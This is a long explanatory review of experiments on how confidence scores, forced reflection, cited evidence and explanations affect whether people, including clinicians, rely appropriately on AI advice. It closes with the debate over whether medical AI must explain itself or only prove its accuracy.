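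Explanations can sometimes reveal problems that testing misses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The first was right on 94.0% of the test posts and the second on 88.6%. But the first relied on accidental clues, such as the word "Posting" in the message headers. On web pages from elsewhere, it was right only 57.3% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the second. Crowd workers who saw explanations from both could generally pick the one that would do better on new pages. A test on those pages would also have shown which was better, but someone would first have needed a reason to run it.

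## What helps people rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong?

Explanations on their own do little to help people catch an AI system's mistakes, so researchers have tried four other approaches. Each has a cost:

| Approach | What it changes | Tested on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing confidence | The user sees how likely each answer is to be right | Income predictions, exam and trivia questions | Developers need a score that is itself accurate |
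| Thinking first | The user has to decide, wait or ask before seeing the advice | Meal choices, predictions about students | Time and effort, even when the advice is right |
| Evidence | The user can compare the answer with a source | Fact-checking, general questions | Reading time, and someone has to find reliable sources |
| Adapting to trust | The user sees arguments for the answer when trust is low and against it when trust is high | Science questions, diagnoses from written cases | The user has to keep reporting how much she trusts the system |

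### Showing how confident the system is

A confidence score applies to one answer, so unlike an overall accuracy figure, it might help people judge individual cases. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 crowd workers to predict whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age and occupation. For each of 40 people, participants gave their own answer and then chose whether to keep it or use a machine-learning model's. Half the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

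Participants who saw the model's confidence scores used its answers more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see the scores used its answers about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. The scores helped participants calibrate their trust case by case, but didn't make their final decisions significantly more accurate.

The researchers suggest that the same cases were hard for both the model and the participants. Participants mostly agreed with the model already when its confidence was high, and they were no more accurate than it was when its confidence was low. Suppose a model is right on 60% of its low-confidence cases and a user is right on 55% of them. She has good reason to doubt the model on those cases, but replacing its answers with her own would lower her accuracy. To benefit from a warning, she needs information the model lacks. The experiment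 was also small, with 36 people in each half, so it could have missed a modest gain.

A confidence score can help only if it matches how often the model is right. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this match for their model, but warn that many classifiers' scores are inaccurate. People may follow a misleading score anyway. In their fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues balanced the claims so that the model's certainty did not indicate whether its verdict was right. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and only 47% of the low-certainty ones.

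Exaggerated confidence can improve decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which people decided more accurately when a model appeared more confident than it was. This could happen when people rely too little on an accurate system, because the exaggeration would lead them to follow its advice more often. But they would also follow more of its mistakes, and anyone who discovered the exaggeration would have good reason to ignore later confidence scores.

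A model's confidence scores, like a user's trust, can be right on average without showing which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that language models have this problem to some degree. In one example, a model would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

### What language models know and what readers think they know

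Chatbot users don't normally see a confidence score, so they have to judge an answer from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' judgements with the probabilities that three older language models assigned to their own answers. In the first round of experiments, 122 people read the models' answers to exam and trivia questions, along with the models' ordinary explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

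Readers were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one got the higher estimate from readers only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their likely mistakes that their explanations didn't convey.

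In the second round, 179 people saw answers that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They were more confident in answers that were worded with more certainty. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence, by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. Readers' estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the exam questions did not. As in the income experiment, readers probably lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

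*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the wording of an answer has a large effect on whether people rely on it. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", but only 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's". People seem to treat an answer as fairly confident when it doesn't mention certainty, which is a problem if models seldom express doubt.

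In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) added expressions of uncertainty to a language model's answers. According to Warren and colleagues, this reduced over-reliance. The result is more encouraging than the simulation's, but it depends on the model expressing doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong. If the model hedged every answer, users could not tell which ones to check.

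Questions with one right answer are also a limited test. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that models working as agents must repeatedly decide whether to act, check their results or ask for help. A model might give sensible confidence scores on a quiz and still fail to ask for help before making a serious mistake.

### Making people think first

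Another approach changes when people see the advice. Doctors have long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt hasty judgements, and psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 crowd workers who received AI advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

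In the ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away, sometimes with a confidence score. The three forcing designs made them decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to request it. The results for the first choice, which ingredient to remove, were:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
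| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy also hardly changed. We estimate from the table that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs seem to have made people more sceptical of right advice as well as wrong advice. Right advice was three times as common, so the extra errors on it probably offset most of the gain.

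According to the paper's summary, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The evidence is weaker than that suggests. Participants who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, but this is only a correlation. Average willingness to use the system was 3.78 out of 5 for the ordinary designs and 3.62 for the forcing designs, and average trust was 3.91 and 3.72, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, though people did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

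The benefits may also be uneven. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort choose both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement more often (11% of the time, up from 2%). People who enjoy it less showed no significant improvement on this measure, though both groups got better at choosing which ingredient to remove.

A later study, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), found that deciding before seeing an AI's prediction can make over-reliance worse. It asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. Participants who had to decide first had about 1.6 times the odds of accepting wrong advice, whether or not they also saw an explanation. The researchers suggest that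 people who had already spent time on a case were more open to a second opinion.

The difference in tasks may partly explain the conflict. In the meal experiment, the AI missed an ingredient that people could see in the picture, so they could catch the mistake with a little thought. In the student experiment, people could not look up whether a student would graduate. Thinking first may help mainly when people can find the answer themselves, as the account based on the effort of checking would predict. Neither study tested this, and other differences, such as the bonus for the best performers in the meal experiment, could also matter.

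Earlier work on having people decide before seeing the AI's advice was more favourable. Spillner and colleagues cite one study in which deciding first improved people's performance, and another in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI system less often when they had to decide first. Agreeing less often is an improvement only if the advice people reject is mostly wrong.

### Giving people evidence

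Sources can help users check whether an answer is true, even if they don't know how the system produced it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied explanations, sources and inconsistencies in language models' answers to questions. Warren and colleagues report that answers with sources were associated with less over-reliance, and that visible inconsistencies also helped to reduce it. For example, an answer might say that one river is longer than another but give lengths that show the opposite. Designers can't count on inconsistencies, though, because a better model's wrong answers may not contradict themselves.

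People clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time, so many who benefited can't have read the linked pages. Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of the sources mattered more than their contents. But the researchers had chosen sources with correct, high-quality information. A chatbot could make a false answer look just as credible by attaching respectable links to it.

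In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the model's verdict, which made checking much easier. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim, and three never opened any. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. These figures did not differ significantly among people who saw written reasons for the verdict, reasons for the model's uncertainty, or no explanation.

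This is a useful degree of selectivity, but we can't tell how much of it came from the documents, because every participant had them. Participants could also choose "do more research" instead of using a verdict, so they could avoid a mistake without knowing what was wrong. The researchers removed the source names and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Participants complained about the missing names, and some looked for statistics as a sign of credibility instead.

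People seem to have read the explanations instead of checking some of the documents. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Those with explanations did not over-rely on the AI significantly more, perhaps because the explanations quoted the relevant parts of the documents.

Outside experiments, chatbots often mention evidence without providing it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations. In about 369,000 of these, the user was replying to a chatbot answer that made a checkable claim or recommendation. About 32% of those answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. In a small check, the software that detected appeals to authority was right only about two thirds of the time, but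 errors at that rate would not explain such a large gap.

Users questioned 29% of the checkable answers, either by asking for support or by disputing them. Both reactions were more common after answers that contained links or suggested checking. Expressions of uncertainty were less strongly associated with questioning. The likelihood of asking for support rather than accepting the answer was 1.10 times as high after uncertain answers as after others, and the likelihood of disputing rather than accepting it was 1.04 times as high. The subject and stage of the conversation predicted users' reactions better than the features of the answer did, though neither predicted them well.

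These figures can't show that links make people more careful. A chatbot may be more likely to include a link when the subject is controversial, and people may question answers on those subjects anyway. The researchers also couldn't tell whether users were right to object or whether they checked answers elsewhere. People mostly shared these conversations publicly or agreed to have them collected, so the conversations may not represent ordinary use.

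### Adapting to the user's trust

The interventions so far treat all users alike, although someone who trusts a system too much needs different help from someone who trusts it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested a simulated assistant that adapts its help to this difference. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors chose diagnoses for written cases. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

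Doctors' reliance on the AI depended strongly on their previous trust rating. When the AI's diagnosis differed from their own, they accepted 26% of its wrong answers if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right answers if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The adaptive assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5 and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Srinivasan and Thomason added the share of wrong advice that people followed to the share of right advice that they rejected. Supporting reasons reduced this total by 9% to 38% at moments of low trust, depending on the task, and reasons against the answer reduced it by 19% to 36% at moments of high trust. The often-quoted "up to 38%" is the best result for supporting reasons alone, at moments of low trust. Giving both kinds of reasons at the appropriate moments worked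 better overall than giving either kind alone.

Showing supporting reasons for every answer worked less well and made the doctors less accurate, which suggests that timing matters. But some of the gains may have come simply from interrupting people when their trust was high, since a forced 10-second pause at those moments also reduced over-reliance. A delay with the message "AI is thinking" did not help when trust was low, which makes it more likely that the supporting reasons themselves did.

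Each group had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. A few distrustful people could also account for many of the low-trust moments, because the researchers counted decisions rather than averaging each person's results. Improvements were similar when a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, replaced the simulated assistant. At moments of low or high trust, final accuracy was 67.8% with adaptive reasons and 58.4% without them.

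This design would be hard to use in practice. Participants rated their trust after every problem, and methods for inferring trust from their behaviour worked poorly. They also learned the right answer immediately, which a doctor or loan officer often can't. A user's trust may also be low because the system is bad, and an assistant that gives reasons to accept its advice whenever trust falls could then talk her out of a correct judgement. For this reason, Srinivasan and Thomason urge developers to tell users that the system is estimating their trust.

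### Which results have been repeated?

The best-supported finding is that people respond to the confidence an AI expresses. Several teams have found this across different tasks, with confidence expressed in numbers or in words. There is much less evidence that expressed confidence improves decisions. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Steyvers and colleagues found an improvement, though uncertain wording reduced over-reliance in a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues.

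Results for cognitive forcing are mixed. Two teams found in experiments that a pause helps, but deciding first reduced over-reliance in some studies and increased it in another. The main evidence that sources help is the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues. The fact-checking experiment is consistent with that study but did not test the effect of evidence separately. Trust-adaptive reasons have worked in several experiments, all by the same two researchers.

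None of these experiments followed people through months of real use. The income task took about half an hour, and the meal and student tasks about 15 minutes. Biswas and Lin studied real conversations but did not test an intervention. The effects could easily fade, since people may learn to ignore a confidence score they see every day or look away during a forced pause. The effects could also grow if people learned which warnings to take seriously. To find out, an organisation could introduce one of these designs for some of its staff and track over time how often they accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

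## What happens when clinicians are given explained AI advice?

Clinicians tend to report more trust in an AI system when it explains its advice, but explanations have done little to make their diagnoses more accurate. In most experiments that included wrong advice, explanations did not help clinicians notice the errors. Experiments with crowd workers and students had similar results, so lack of expertise is probably not the main reason explanations help so little.

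### What the reviews found

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found only ten studies, up to March 2023, that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Five reported that explanations raised trust and three found no effect. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending partly on their form. None of the ten was at low risk of bias, so weaknesses in the methods could have distorted every result.

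A count like this also gives very different studies equal weight. One of the five favourable studies did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. Another surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who saw AI results as more explainable were more inclined to trust them. This correlation could arise if physicians who like AI rate it highly on everything. One of the three studies that found no effect had two participants.

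There is more research on medical imaging, but most of the studies are small. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explained AI, with a median of ten clinicians each. They counted the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
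|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row matters most for patients, and it has the fewest studies and the worst results. Only eight of the 51 studies were at low risk of bias, partly because the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. The largest of the eight had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts.

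Most of what we know about clinicians' trust in AI comes from their own reports. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on clinicians' own ratings. Clinicians' ratings of their understanding can also mislead. In one of the imaging studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the system's explanations.

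Strong and colleagues also report less favourable results for explanations than those in the first three rows of the table. Of 53 studies that dealt with explanations or stated uncertainty, 38 reported that these helped clinicians interpret the AI or make accurate diagnoses. But 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance, so at least seven studies must have found both.

### Diagnoses with and without explanations

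In at least one of the 23 favourable results for diagnosis, the AI's answers improved accuracy more than its explanations did. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI system's prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Ud Din and colleagues count the result as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but most of the rise came before the neurosurgeons saw the heatmaps.

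Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found much the same in skin cancer. They asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in three similar stages. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses in both studies (for the skin images, an average that gives melanomas and moles equal weight):

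| Clinicians | Alone | With the AI's answer | With answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Clinicians judging skin images | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |

The last step, adding explanations, made no statistically significant difference in either study. With explanations, the neurosurgeons got about seven more readings right out of 875, and 31% of the changes they made because of the heatmaps were wrong. Clinicians in both studies saw the explanations last, so practice could account for even this small gain.

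Chanda and colleagues gave explanations a better chance of helping than most researchers do. Their system looked for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or thick branching lines, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. It then named those features and outlined them on the image. The clinicians still did not become significantly more accurate. We can't blame this on an explanation invented after the fact, because the named features determined the diagnosis.

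The clinicians did report more trust, but the paper's headline figure of a 17.5% average increase overstates the change. The average trust score rose only from about 6.7 to just under 7.0, or by 3% to 4%. The larger figure is probably an average of the percentage changes for individual images. That average can be positive even when the average score hasn't changed, because a rise from 4 to 8 counts as a 100% increase and a fall from 8 to 4 counts as only a 50% decrease.

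Clinicians trusted the system much more when they agreed with it. Average trust was 7.55 when the clinician's diagnosis matched the system's and 4.80 when it didn't, a gap roughly ten times as large as the effect of explanations. In the last stage, clinicians also saw when the system was uncertain, but their average trust was nearly the same for its confident diagnoses (6.95) and its uncertain ones (6.96). They were slightly more confident in their own diagnoses when the system was confident.

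Explanations may help some doctors more than others. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2023) in which 223 physicians reviewed X-rays with and without annotations that served as explanations. The 117 specialists in internal or emergency medicine made more accurate diagnoses with annotations, while the 106 radiologists showed no significant gain. The annotations had no meaningful effect on either group's confidence in their final diagnoses. The paper's title limits the benefit to correct advice. The evidence for a difference between the groups is weak, because the result for non-radiologists only just reached significance (p = 0.042) and the result for radiologists missed it by a moderate margin (p = 0.12).

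In the skin cancer study, by contrast, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying device) tended to gain slightly more from explanations. Those who rarely used it did best with the AI's answer alone and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. One possible reason for the difference, which neither study tested, is that a mark on an X-ray shows a non-specialist where to look, whereas a list of dermatological features helps only someone who can recognise them.

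Explained advice can also have no effect in a working hospital. Ud Din and colleagues describe an emergency department where 45 physicians received an AI system's predictions and heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study in real clinical settings, at three centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis, so the emergency department result may not be typical.

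### When the advice is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. Clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition). They also saw AI predictions, some from an ordinary model and others from one that the researchers had deliberately biased to make systematic mistakes.

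According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. They were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each set of cases contained nine patients. The explanations were based on images, so a clinician might in principle have noticed the model relying on something irrelevant.

Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the ordinary model's predictions and explanations than without any AI help. The biased model's predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. The 4.4-point gain compares explained advice with no advice, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

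Each clinician saw only six AI predictions, so they had little chance to find a pattern in the mistakes. Clinicians who used a biased model every day might eventually notice one, especially if they learned how their patients fared. The experiment does show that explanations offer little protection against a biased model during the first few cases.

Naiseh and colleagues (2023), whose work Rosenbacke and colleagues review, found a similar pattern among 41 physicians and pharmacists who used an AI system to help with chemotherapy prescriptions. Participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the wrong ones. In the skin cancer study, agreement with the system's wrong diagnoses rose from 63.0% without explanations to 67.9% with them. That difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from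 a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 11.

The largest experiment that Ud Din and colleagues found involved 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps, with or without added numbers, did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so faulty explanation software is unlikely to be the reason. In another experiment, 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations for breast cancer diagnoses. The extra detail lowered their accuracy and made the system harder to understand, but did not significantly change their trust.

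An explanation can make clinicians more accurate overall but less likely to catch the AI's mistakes. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a study in which radiologists diagnosed more accurately with heatmaps than with unexplained predictions, but overruled the AI's mistakes less often. We would expect both results if heatmaps made all advice more persuasive and most of it was right. The same radiologists could do worse with a less accurate system.

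Two small experiments had better results. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and helped them trust the system more appropriately. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their average accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that comparing alternatives makes clinicians think, whereas they can take in a heatmap at a glance.

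This is a reasonable idea, but the evidence for it is weak. A study with six clinicians found that explanations based on typical examples and medical concepts raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. In Naiseh and colleagues' study, prescribers found example-based and counterfactual explanations the easiest to understand, but explanations still did not help them find mistakes.

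Earlier interviews by the same team with 16 physicians and pharmacists suggest how clinicians' use of explanations goes wrong. Some skipped explanations that seemed long, redundant or irrelevant to the patient. Others misunderstood them or looked only for support for what they already believed. Better wording might prevent misunderstandings, but it would not help clinicians who use explanations only to confirm their first impressions.

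### Advice from language models

Physicians do not always benefit from access to a language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* describes a randomised trial from late 2023 in which physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the rest had only the usual resources. HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn’t Improve Physician Accuracy* reports that access to the model made no difference to accuracy. GPT-4 did well on its own, so the physicians may have used it too little or not known how to use it well.

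In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant based on GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. In 140 consultations, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. The doctors had no assistance in the other 120.

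Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, their lists included the correct diagnosis 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The improvement in their first-choice diagnosis was smaller and not statistically significant. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

The assistant also produced suggestions in the background when doctors could not see them. This shows how often doctors would have made the same diagnosis anyway, which ordinary measures of agreement miss. The following percentages, calculated from the paper's counts, show how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's suggestion:

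| Assistant's suggestion | Hidden from the doctor | Visible to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% (47 of 73) | 82% (73 of 89) |
| Wrong | 40% (19 of 47) | 57% (29 of 51) |

Seeing the assistant's suggestion raised doctors' agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and 16 points when it was wrong. Even without seeing the suggestions, the doctors' diagnoses matched the right ones more often than the wrong ones, but seeing a suggestion seems to have swayed them almost equally in both cases. They benefited overall because the assistant was right more often than wrong. The increase for wrong suggestions was not statistically significant, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

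The gains appeared mainly in the hardest cases, and doctors did slightly worse with the assistant in the easiest ones. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the researchers defined a case as hard if doctors without the assistant had done badly on it. Some cases will have counted as hard through bad luck alone, and doctors with the assistant would tend to do better on those even if it didn't help. One of the paper's authors works for the company that makes the assistant. Every suggestion came with reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the reasons made doctors more or less willing to accept mistaken suggestions.

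The trial of AI-trained physicians that Sánchez describes is stronger evidence that a language model's mistakes can harm doctors' reasoning.

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of an explanation's format with those of the system's reliability. Twenty-two general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with a simulated conversational AI that explained its advice with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text, and gave wrong advice either rarely or more often. Each doctor chose between three diagnoses for each of 40 cases.

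The format of the explanations changed doctors' trust in the system but not their accuracy. Average trust ranged from 3.02 out of 5 for tables to 4.17 for highlighted text, while accuracy stayed between 95.5% and 97.3%. The system's reliability affected both, and it affected trust more than the format did. Trust was 4.66 and accuracy was 97.5% with the more reliable version, compared with 2.72 and 95.5% with the less reliable one.

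Accuracy was so high that a better format could have improved it only slightly. The experiment also had no condition without explanations, so it can compare formats but can't show whether explanations helped. Doctors could study each case for up to 90 seconds before seeing the advice, which may be why they did well even with the less reliable version.

### What clinicians say they want

Interviews suggest that many clinicians would use explanations selectively. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina a prototype that estimates the risk of treatment failing. One said they would probably open an explanation only when the system's estimate differed from their own. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 heart specialists and nurses, some of whom wanted a quick overview by default, with more detail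 available when a prediction didn't convince them.

Opening explanations only after a disagreement is a sensible way to save time, but it misses the mistakes that the person and the system share. Take the earlier example of a person who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. They agree on 56 cases in 100. Both are right in 48 of these and wrong in the other 8, which the person would never check.

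The strategy also depends on clinicians forming their own opinion first. The assistant in the simulated consultations displayed suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient, so a doctor might never reach an independent diagnosis to compare with them. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

An eye-tracking study cited by Ud Din and colleagues found that physicians did not pay more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. They may not have realised the advice was unsafe, in which case a plan to consult explanations when something seems wrong would not have helped them.

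Clinicians also like explanations that match their own reasoning. Ten of the 15 people in the cardiology study said this about a bar chart of how much each blood test contributed to a patient's risk, and 12 ranked it first among three formats. But ten also complained that a simpler explanation, a rule based on two blood tests, told them nothing new. One doctor said, "I don't need the AI to restate it." An explanation that tells clinicians something new is more useful for catching mistakes, but it is more likely to look wrong to them.

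In the skin cancer study, clinicians' trust depended far more on whether the system agreed with their diagnosis than on whether it picked out the same features. When the diagnoses matched, trust was only very slightly higher if the features did too (a correlation of 0.087), a much weaker effect than the interviews might suggest.

Some clinicians want explanations to help them decide what to do. An HIV clinician who already knew which patients were at risk said, "I need something to intervene on." Another would arrange transport if the explanation showed that half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport. Such an explanation could be useful, but it describes the model's calculation, so a clinician would still need to check whether transport was the patient's real problem.

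The heart specialists looked at counterfactual explanations, which showed how different blood results would have lowered the predicted risk. One cardiologist thought these showed which treatments to pursue. Another pointed out that one suggested sodium level would be fatal, and that the explanations could lead a doctor to wrongly order a transfusion to raise a patient's haemoglobin. Expertise helped clinicians find faults in the explanations, but the interviews did not test whether it would also help them spot wrong predictions.

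Clinicians also say they want to know how certain a system is. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried a model that suggests one of four treatments. The psychologists valued charts that showed the model's uncertainty and the evidence for and against each suggestion. In the skin cancer study, however, stated uncertainty had no effect on trust. The two studies displayed uncertainty differently, and a psychologist exploring a new tool in an interview has more time to think about it than a clinician working through a series of images.

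In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of the 22 professionals interviewed worried about AI giving wrong answers with confidence. A surgeon warned that "a junior doctor may not feel able to question it". The mammogram experiment supports the concern about junior doctors, but it also suggests that senior doctors can be misled.

Clinicians in these interviews describe trust as depending on how a system performs in use. Five participants in the cardiology study said that trust would take a long time to develop and would depend on continued use. An HIV clinician who distrusted AI was willing to run the system alongside normal practice to see whether it helped. The Danish psychologists wanted continuing data on the model's performance and would trust it only for low-risk screening, with safeguards such as alerts for suicide risk. Intensive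 care staff cared more about whether a warning was accurate than whether two explanations of it agreed.

Experiments have hardly tested this kind of trust. None of the 51 imaging studies examined whether clinicians learn over time when to rely on a system, or whether they gradually stop reading its explanations. The interviews can't answer these questions either, because they were mostly about prototypes. The HIV clinicians saw a static mock-up with three invented patients, and the heart specialists saw one prediction explained in three ways.

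Whether clinicians come to trust a system for good reasons will depend on what they can learn from using it. The HIV model was designed to predict the next four months, so a clinic could compare its predictions with later blood tests. A heart failure warning is harder to judge, because treatment may prevent the event the system predicted.

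## Should medical AI have to explain itself, or is proven accuracy enough?

When a tool helps a clinician diagnose a patient, good evidence that the tool is accurate matters more than an explanation of each output. But that evidence is often missing, and patients should be able to examine the reasons for decisions about who gets a scarce treatment.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) examined the arguments in 34 publications and found no consensus or trend towards one over the six years they covered. It describes two camps. One follows the philosopher Alex John London, who puts accuracy first. The other follows Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and acting justly).

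Part of the disagreement is about what counts as explaining. Blackman and Veerapen think many arguments for explanations are really arguments for transparency about how developers trained and tested a system.

### The case for putting accuracy first

Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribe lithium to steady patients' moods because it works, although they don't know exactly how. In a 2019 essay that Blackman and Veerapen quote, London argues that knowledge of causes in medicine is so incomplete that careful testing is often a better guide than theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

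London also points out that using a less accurate system harms patients. Suppose that 1,000 people have a cancer, and that an opaque system detects it in 950 of them while an explainable one detects it in 920. The explanations would have to help doctors find 30 of the 80 missed cases just to match the opaque system.

Critics reply that AI is not much like a drug. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, note that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A doctor who prescribes lithium also knows her own reasons for doing so, and can decide against it if her patient is very different from the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can also compare her patient with the people in an AI system's training data. This is a fair reply, but only if the developer publishes who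 those people were.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that current explanation methods can't support decisions about individual patients, and that developers should concentrate on rigorous validation. As Cinà, Röber and colleagues summarise the problem in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), users often can't tell whether an explanation of one case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, the doctor sees a kidney, but she can't know whether the system recognised it or responded to something else in the same place. Ghassemi does see a use for explanations in auditing, where they can help people find a system's flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of one of her talks.

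Cinà and colleagues defend explanations of individual cases when the data come from health records. A doctor can interpret a high glucose reading, unlike a single pixel, and judge whether it should matter for this patient.

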